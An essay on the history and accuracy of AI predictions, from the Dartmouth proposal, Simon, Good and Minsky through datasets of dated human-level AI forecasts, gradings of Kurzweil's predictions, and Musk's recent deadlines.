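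The Dartmouth organisers wrote only that they thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer, not that it would solve AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, nevertheless call the predictions very wrong, because every task proved much harder than the organisers had expected and remained unfinished in 2014. That verdict applies better to what the organisers hoped for than to what they wrote. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Machines now use language and solve many such problems, but nobody wrote the precise description of intelligence that the organisers had in mind. Developers mostly achieved these results by training machines on enormous numbers of examples.

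Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to believe the proposal. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages, so they had direct feedback about what computers could do. They split the problem into parts and knew that a machine couldn't simply try every possibility. By the standards of research on expert judgement, this was about as good as an AI prediction could get. One warning sign was the machines' limited memory. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, so anyone who thought such a computer could match a person had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

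### Simon's chess champion and his twenty years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Heuristics are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer.

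Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them at length. He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

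The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. A program proved an arguably important theorem in 1996, the Robbins conjecture, which was an algebra question from the 1930s. The music prediction is harder to resolve, since Simon didn't say how many critics had to agree, and he had already heard from "a competent judge" that the Illiac computer's compositions were interesting. Psychology has never taken the form he expected.

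Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were still "very few". One could learn to tell two letters apart, another proved theorems in logic, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several knew the rudiments of chess. The forecast required a huge leap, from the rudiments to the world championship in ten years. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at it, "because I knew too much about chess". People's memories of their own foresight are not very reliable, and this one puts the talk in the wrong year. But forecasting computer chess plausibly took knowledge of chess as well as of computers.

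In his most quoted line, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he explained why people would still have jobs, using *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker should do the tasks at which they are relatively most productive, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can finish 100 sets of accounts or serve two customers, while a person can finish one set of accounts or serve one customer. The machine is better at both, but a person who serves one customer frees it for half an hour, enough for 50 more sets of accounts, so more gets done if people serve the customers. Simon expected people to keep this advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face service.

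Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, but that probably overstates how much it helps Simon. Comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything better, so he could have meant the famous sentence literally. As a forecast of what machines could do by 1980, it was badly wrong. The context does show that he wasn't predicting people would have nothing left to do. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's 1960 predictions about how people and machines would divide the work had held up "remarkably well". By 1965, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, Simon was using the principle to answer people who feared that machines would replace them. His argument was that people and machines could both be fully employed whatever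 their relative productivity, which leaves open how much the work would pay.

### Good's moving dates

Irving Good, the mathematician and cryptologist whose idea of self-improving machines Hawking later repeated, gave dates more often than any of the others. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989, with a central estimate of 1979. The range leaves more room for delay than for early success, which is sensible for a difficult project.

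His estimate also had a condition that is easy to miss. It applied only if someone built the brain within the next 100 years, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he meant 60% by that, and that he was 80% confident in his range if the condition held. The chance he gave to the years 1972–1989 would then be:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

On these invented figures, Good gave the brain slightly less than an even chance of arriving in the period he named. The range was still far too narrow, because it would leave a chance of only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for all the other years up to 2059, including the seven decades after 1989.

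| Written | What Good expected | When | Years from writing to central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that bring explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine | "More probable than not" before 2001 | None given |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, based his argument on evolution. Life took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of them in human form, so he thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more again. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that machines might only become "fantastically useful" for finding information, translate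 languages, and quickly write uninspired music and poetry. He thought this outcome less likely than his main forecast, but it describes the chatbots of the early 2020s fairly well.

In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected its builders to use a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, and to train it by reward and punishment. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks, so he was much better at guessing the method than the date. (He also suggested linking the units by tiny radio transmitters, which nobody needed.)

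Muehlhauser found the last date in the table in Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, two years later for every year that passed. He deserves credit for publishing new dates, but even 2004, the end of his final range, passed without the machine he predicted.

### Minsky and the magazine

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without seeing it, but because he said "may", his prediction wasn't strictly wrong. In 1967 he was much firmer, saying he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation means 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. This prediction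 clearly failed, because by then a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and told an interviewer in the 1990s that the quotation was "made up".

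Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though the historian Daniel Crevier says it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with him, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

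The quotation therefore doesn't belong in Minsky's track record, but he was not a cautious forecaster. He later recalled that around 1970 he had believed in "realism", meaning that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years, a line he credited to McCarthy. Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's version back only to 1977, and Minsky's approval of it only to 1981. What Minsky said in 1967 is much better evidence of what he believed then.

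### The cautious voices

In 1977, McCarthy gave an estimate of "five to 500 years". He said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His range, 1982 to 2477, is so wide that it could hardly be wrong and is not much use for planning, but he did at least acknowledge that nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come. He had probably learned this caution from experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

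The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider made a cautious forecast in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Until then, he expected a partnership in which people set the goals and judged the results while computers did the routine work. He allowed five years to develop it and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was right about the partnership, which has lasted several times longer than fifteen years.

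Although Shannon had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, he wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Two years earlier he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of a neural network, though today's networks run on digital chips.

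At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Optimists were a minority in a 1972 poll of computer scientists, in which about a quarter of those asked expected human-level machines within twenty years.

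Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He guessed that after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't really know this, since he already knew what had happened.

### Dreyfus's criticism

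The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the period's best-known attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. He had no background in computing and compared AI researchers to alchemists, neither of which helped him persuade them. Even so, Muehlhauser found his report impressive in hindsight, as did Armstrong and colleagues.

Dreyfus noticed that AI projects tended to start with a quick success, followed by grand claims and then unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and it did. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects without conscious reasoning, and that programs of the time had nothing comparable. The lack of these abilities remained a serious obstacle for decades. He also expected strong computer chess to be a long way off, and he was right about play at world-champion level.

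Dreyfus went wrong when he treated these difficulties as limits of digital computers. He thought that such machines could not deal with the ambiguity of language, that "the boundary may be near", and that researchers would in the long run have to think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers now translate, follow context across long conversations and recognise objects in photographs. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the 1960s. Read that way, his claims have held up well, because the systems that learned to cope with ambiguity did so from examples. But that reading does not easily explain his call for non-digital machines.

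Armstrong and colleagues note that in 1965 a sensible reader would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong. They think the computer scientists should at least have seriously considered that he might be partly right, and watched whether the pattern he described continued. They don't conclude that outsiders deserve more trust in general, since most outsiders' predictions fail.

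### What went wrong in the reasoning

The optimists judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for a person. Chess and logic are difficult for people, so a program that managed either seemed close to general intelligence. In *This Could Be Important*, Pamela McCorduck writes that Newell and Simon's early programs seemed to confirm an old belief that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence". She and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum reported that early researchers expected the principles behind great chess to explain intelligent behaviour in general. But tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, were among the hardest to program, a pattern researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

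Early programs also worked on problems small enough to solve by search. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* describes how Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine proved a few simple theorems before its searches rapidly became far too slow. If a program has b possible moves at each step and a solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ sequences to consider. With ten choices per step, a three-step proof is one of 1,000 sequences, and a twelve-step proof is one of a trillion. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Success on short proofs was therefore very little evidence that a program could find long ones, unless it had a good way to ignore nearly all the sequences.

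In 1982 a writer for Fortune magazine used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that a simple system that works is the first step to a practical, intelligent one. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, found the field growing very fast, but a few years later he saw that its methods often failed on larger problems. Newell recognised the difficulty too. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) describes how, after the first burst of programs, he focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

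Armstrong and colleagues also argue that the Dartmouth group, who understood concepts such as "culture" informally, assumed they could capture all of that understanding in a formal model because they could capture a little of it. Giving part of a program a familiar human name made it seem more capable than it was.

### How much to discount later optimism

These optimistic AI forecasts were late by different factors, so a single multiplier could not have corrected them all. Simon predicted that chess would take ten years and it took forty, a factor of four. Turing predicted that a successful chatbot would take fifty years and it took about 75, a factor of one and a half. Applying Simon's factor to Turing's forecast would have moved the expected date to 2150.

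There were also fewer false alarms about human-level AI than people often assume. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and some of these saved companies a lot of money. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end in a collapse. The failed forecasts of human-level AI came mainly from one period and from a few people who knew and influenced one another, so they shouldn't each be counted as an independent failure.

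The blog Conversable Economist argued in 2020 that the failed predictions of 1957 don't prove later optimism wrong, but that leading experts may be so excited by progress that they understate the difficulties. That is reasonable advice. But the same post also judged that AI was still a considerable distance from Simon's vision of machines that handle the full range of human problems, and AI has since covered much of that distance.

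The history is more useful for checking whether a new forecast repeats the old mistakes. Someone who predicts human-level AI from success at one game is reasoning as Simon did. The argument is stronger when one system already writes programs, proves theorems and explains contracts, because the forecaster no longer has to assume that skill at one task will carry over to the rest. Recent forecasts have also moved earlier, whereas Good's moved later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But it also found that the field lacks forecasts that have already come due and could show how well calibrated its methods are, so today's forecasters have little more evidence of their own accuracy than Simon had.

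The famous predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write down their expectations. Spectacularly wrong predictions are also more entertaining to quote than statements from researchers who declined to guess.

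## What collections of dated predictions show

Predictions gathered systematically should be a fairer sample than famous quotations. Some researchers have listed every predicted date they could find for the arrival of human-level AI, and others have graded everything one futurist predicted for a particular year.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala worked from the best-known list of dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, had paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search literature published since 1950, and they found 257 predictions about AI. Most gave no date. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline predictions*, his first write-up of the data, that even the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies counted as a prediction. Ninety-five of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI or could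 be read as giving one.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the stated year if the predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some people had dated only a partial AI, or one far beyond human level. He did not adjust those dates, because the list held about equal numbers of each. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, since they can describe either a range or a deadline.

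These choices can shift a date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which documents a later, cleaned version of the list, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, yet the midpoint rule could place them 50 years apart. Armstrong published his rules in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited readers to make their own estimates. The list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

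The dates were widely scattered. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven predictions pointed beyond 2100. Even without those seven, Armstrong and colleagues later calculated, the dates had a standard deviation of 26 years. If they followed a bell curve with that spread, at most about 15% of them could lie within five years of the truth, wherever the truth turned out to be. (Some of the spread comes from people writing in different decades, not from disagreement.)

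The predicted dates were so scattered that most had to be wrong, but the scatter doesn't show which ones. Only 15 of the 95 dates had passed by 2012, so the collection could then show predictors' habits but very little about their accuracy.

### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Expertise did not seem to improve the predictions, as the theory of expert judgement would lead one to expect.

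The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority" there. That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who had built a model would therefore have been counted as a "non-expert".

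Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. The experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist whose 1970 article Minsky disowned, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

Armstrong then gave new figures, using AI Impacts' division of the predictors into four groups. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on human-level AI. The last column comes from the cleaned list and shows the median year after which predictors thought human-level AI was more likely than not.

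| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, but the last column is based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others, so a few people could change it a lot. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the pattern even if the groups don't differ in knowledge. The corrected data remove one reason for thinking that expertise makes no difference, but they don't show that experts are accurate.

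### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that predictors prefer dates after they retire.

The collection gives the joke some support. Across both original groups, 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, more than for any other part of the range. But almost two-thirds fell outside that period, and Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' share "weak evidence".

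The lack of change in predicted waits over time provides stronger support. If predictors were tracking progress towards a fixed goal, the predicted wait should shrink as the decades pass. In the cleaned list, the year of a prediction and the predicted wait had a weak positive correlation of 0.13, so if anything the wait grew slightly. However, most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect.

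A constant wait is also not always foolish. Suppose a forecaster thinks that every year brings the same chance p of the decisive breakthrough. The median wait m is then:

m = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

If a forecaster always gives the breakthrough a 3.4% chance of happening in the next year, their median forecast is 20 years away, and it stays at 20 for as long as the breakthrough hasn't happened. Such a forecaster could honestly have said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. But they would have had to believe that they had learned nothing from forty years of research about how close the goal was.

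Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 failed predictions had nearly the same distribution of waiting times as the whole list, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference, using an imaginary case similar to this one. In each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2012, three of the four ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures include a larger share of short waits than the full set does, because short predictions come due first. In the real data, the failures resembled the whole list, so later predictors must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

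A more direct comparison by AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar gaps between the date of the prediction and the date predicted. If the earlier methods were bad, this similarity is a reason to doubt the later ones.

All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, of the time. This is partly because sceptics then tended to say that AI was impossible. As Armstrong noted in *AI timeline predictions*, a person who says "never" gives no date and so does not appear on the graph. The list contains no prediction from before the 1990s of a wait longer than 50 years.

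### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Another popular theory is that people predict that exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named it the Maes–Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data.

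Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. In 12 of these (22%), the predicted date fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is close to what chance would produce. If the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall within five years of it.

AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law by looking at predictors' ages. If everybody expected AI at the end of their lives, someone ten years older would expect it about ten years sooner, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. In the cleaned list it was −0.017, so the law seems to be false for human-level AI. Maes's original observation, which was about copying minds, could still be right, because copying a mind would save its owner from death and human-level AI by itself would not.

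### Whose predictions were they?

The cleaned list is shorter than the original. AI Impacts took out duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, added a few that were missing, and ended up with 65. Muehlhauser looked at who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had discussed such topics on a few mailing lists since the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together that makes 46 of 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser puts another 29 under "other", which can't be right if the total is 65.)

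Kruel's interviewees were a varied group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But they answered similar questions at about the same time, so their answers are closer to one survey than to 23 separate pieces of evidence. The 1990s futurists had spent years reading one another's arguments, so their 18 dates aren't independent either.

The search may also have favored predictions that the searchers could easily find through their own contacts. MIRI, which paid for the search, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that researchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have compiled a rather different list.

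AI Impacts compared the list with surveys of similar people to estimate how far public predictions differ from private opinions. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same ones. Overall, the survey dates were later by something like a decade. This fits the suspicion that people with startling views are more eager to publish them, although the groups were only roughly matched. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies no substantial biases other than such biases towards early dates. It concludes that AI predictions are probably less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

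### The same dates in late 2026

The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates was 2030, in both the original list and the cleaned one. That date looks much more reasonable now than it would have in 2012, when many readers would have taken it as a sign that the predictors were over-excited. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

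If those estimates are about right, the AGI researchers and futurists, with medians of 2033 and 2030, will prove the most accurate groups in the table, and the other AI researchers' predictions will be around fifteen or twenty years too late. A reader who corrected for the enthusiasts' bias by trusting the other AI researchers would then have been less accurate.

That verdict is provisional. The best AI systems of December 2026 still can't do all the intellectual work that people do, so the predictions for 2025 and 2026 are already wrong on a strict definition of AI, though somebody could argue that they were right on a loose one. If predictions for the early 2030s come true, that won't prove that the enthusiasts knew something, because a person who answered "twenty years" in every decade would also have said in 2012 that AI was coming in 2032.

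### Kurzweil's record

Human-level AI can arrive only once, if at all, so predicting it can't give anyone much of a track record. A futurist who predicts a hundred smaller things for the same year is easier to assess. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many such predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 at length.

Armstrong and colleagues split the description of 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, and one finished all 172. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, which did not grade the statements in a random order, gave harsher grades.

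Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that 42% of the statements were true or weakly true, because many of them were specific. That is a respectable score for ten-year predictions of technology and daily life, though nobody knows how accurate an ordinary well-informed person's predictions would have been in 1999.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong, according to the summary in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* also reports a self-graded set of forecasts for 2025, with 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. People who grade their own forecasts seem to score in the high eighties, in percentage terms, when essentially correct predictions are included.

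Kurzweil also had a reputation to protect. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and that it charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. Diamandis later publicised the 86% figure.

Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Kurzweil did much worse than before. The volunteers marked about half of the statements plainly false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. His predictions about virtual reality were especially bad. All the volunteers agreed, for example, that a convincing artificial sense of touch was not "widely available". They gave him most credit for predicting that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a political problem.

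A few of the failed predictions nearly came true. Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to take place remotely. This was false in 2019 and arguably true in 2020, but because of the pandemic rather than the technological advances he had in mind.

### Other futurists

Dan Luu reviewed a wider set of people in *Futurist predictions* (2022), starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking them by hand. All of them had poor records. Luu rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3% accurate and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's 10%. Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, but he often declared a trend important just before it stopped.

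Kurzweil got 7%, on the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited for his 86%. His scores from different graders show how little a single percentage means:

| Predictions | Graded by | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| 172 statements for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| 105 statements for 2019 | 34 volunteers | About 24% |
| Wikipedia's list | Luu | 7% |

Luu attributes Kurzweil's failures to his assuming that almost everything improves exponentially and adjusting the facts to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year" of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year per year, so their remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. The actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he was predicting the same breakthrough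 for 2029. Over those 15 years his predicted date had moved 18 years later, much as Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine had also moved later.

For contrast, Luu looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, which agrees with Tetlock's findings about foxes and hedgehogs. But Luu's comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because he picked the successful forecasters from memory, knowing that they had succeeded.

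Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable conclusion the same year, after commissioning a grading of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's poor, and that futurists as a whole had done well enough that nobody should dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. That standard is much lower than Luu's, and a person could accept most of the grades in both reviews. If a third of someone's specific predictions for fifty years ahead come true, a planner shouldn't rely on any one of them, but the predictor clearly wasn't just guessing.

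### Why graders disagree

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computation would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". Of all 105 statements, this one divided the volunteers most. They graded each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and their grades for this one had a standard deviation of 1.7. The maximum is 2, when half the graders choose each extreme, so many thought the prediction clearly true and many clearly false. They had all lived through 2019 and knew roughly the same facts, but Kurzweil hadn't said which students he meant. A grader who pictured an American university would see laptops and phones everywhere, while one who pictured a poor family with three children and no broadband would see a serious problem.

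One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's online report of the 2009 results, pointed out that a sentence of the form "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil could count a prediction as correct if a single working product existed, while an outsider might expect to see that product in ordinary homes.

Graders also differ in how they divide the text into predictions. One of the statements for 2009 was that people would harvest the internet's idle computers to make virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Projects such as Folding@home, which used volunteers' machines to model proteins, were harvesting idle computers by then, but whether they matched a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's capacity the grader accepts. A generous grader can call the statement weakly true, while one who requires every part to be right must mark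 it false or leave it ungraded. This can change a score considerably. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%.

The grades still have some value. The volunteers who graded the predictions for 2009 had no stake in the result and followed fixed instructions, so their figure of 42% is more trustworthy than Kurzweil's own 86%. The fall in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 predictions is also probably real, since Armstrong organised both rounds of grading in much the same way.

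### Why nobody has a good score for long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, whatever their subject. He looked for past studies and commissioned a new one from researchers who had already graded a large set of old technology forecasts, but he mainly found that he couldn't learn much from any of these studies.

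Vague wording was the first obstacle to judging these predictions. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet fits that description if "wide" means thousands of users, but not if it means millions.

Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The graders found two sources for the true number, which disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was strictly wrong but would have been accurate enough for most planners.

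Hardly any of the old forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no baseline to compare their accuracy with. Anyone can score well by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, on the same questions.

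The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked how the forecasts turned out. When one method seemed to beat another, the studies rarely had a design that could show why.

Long-range predictions about AI have nearly all of these faults. Most of the 95 dates came without a probability, and the people making them meant different things by AI. Open Philanthropy decided to keep attaching probabilities to its own long-range forecasts about its grants, although it would have to wait ten years or more to learn how good they were.

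## Recent predictions by company leaders, commentators and sceptics

Since 2022, company leaders, commentators and sceptics have made many predictions that come due within a year or two. These are easier to grade than the long-range predictions Muehlhauser studied, because people still roughly agree on what the words meant. When company leaders predicted what AI would be able to do, they were usually right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon, mostly by months and sometimes, in Elon Musk's case, by years. Sceptics have usually been right when they said a promised breakthrough would miss a particular deadline, but they did much worse when they said a breakthrough was out of reach or that progress had stopped.

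### Musk's dates

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has made dated predictions for more than a decade, first about self-driving cars and then about AI in general.

| Said | What would happen | By | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Real self-driving cars | 2017 | Missed |
| 2022 | Human-level AI, most likely | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
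| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met so far |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open |

Of the predictions about AI in general, the one from April 2024 is the clearest miss. By the end of 2025, AI systems knew more facts than any one person but still failed at things most adults find easy. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* grades the claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed.

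The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet Musk $1 million that Musk was wrong, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not reply. When Musk made his prediction for the end of 2027, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, offered another $1 million bet and complained that Musk had quietly moved the date of his old prediction.

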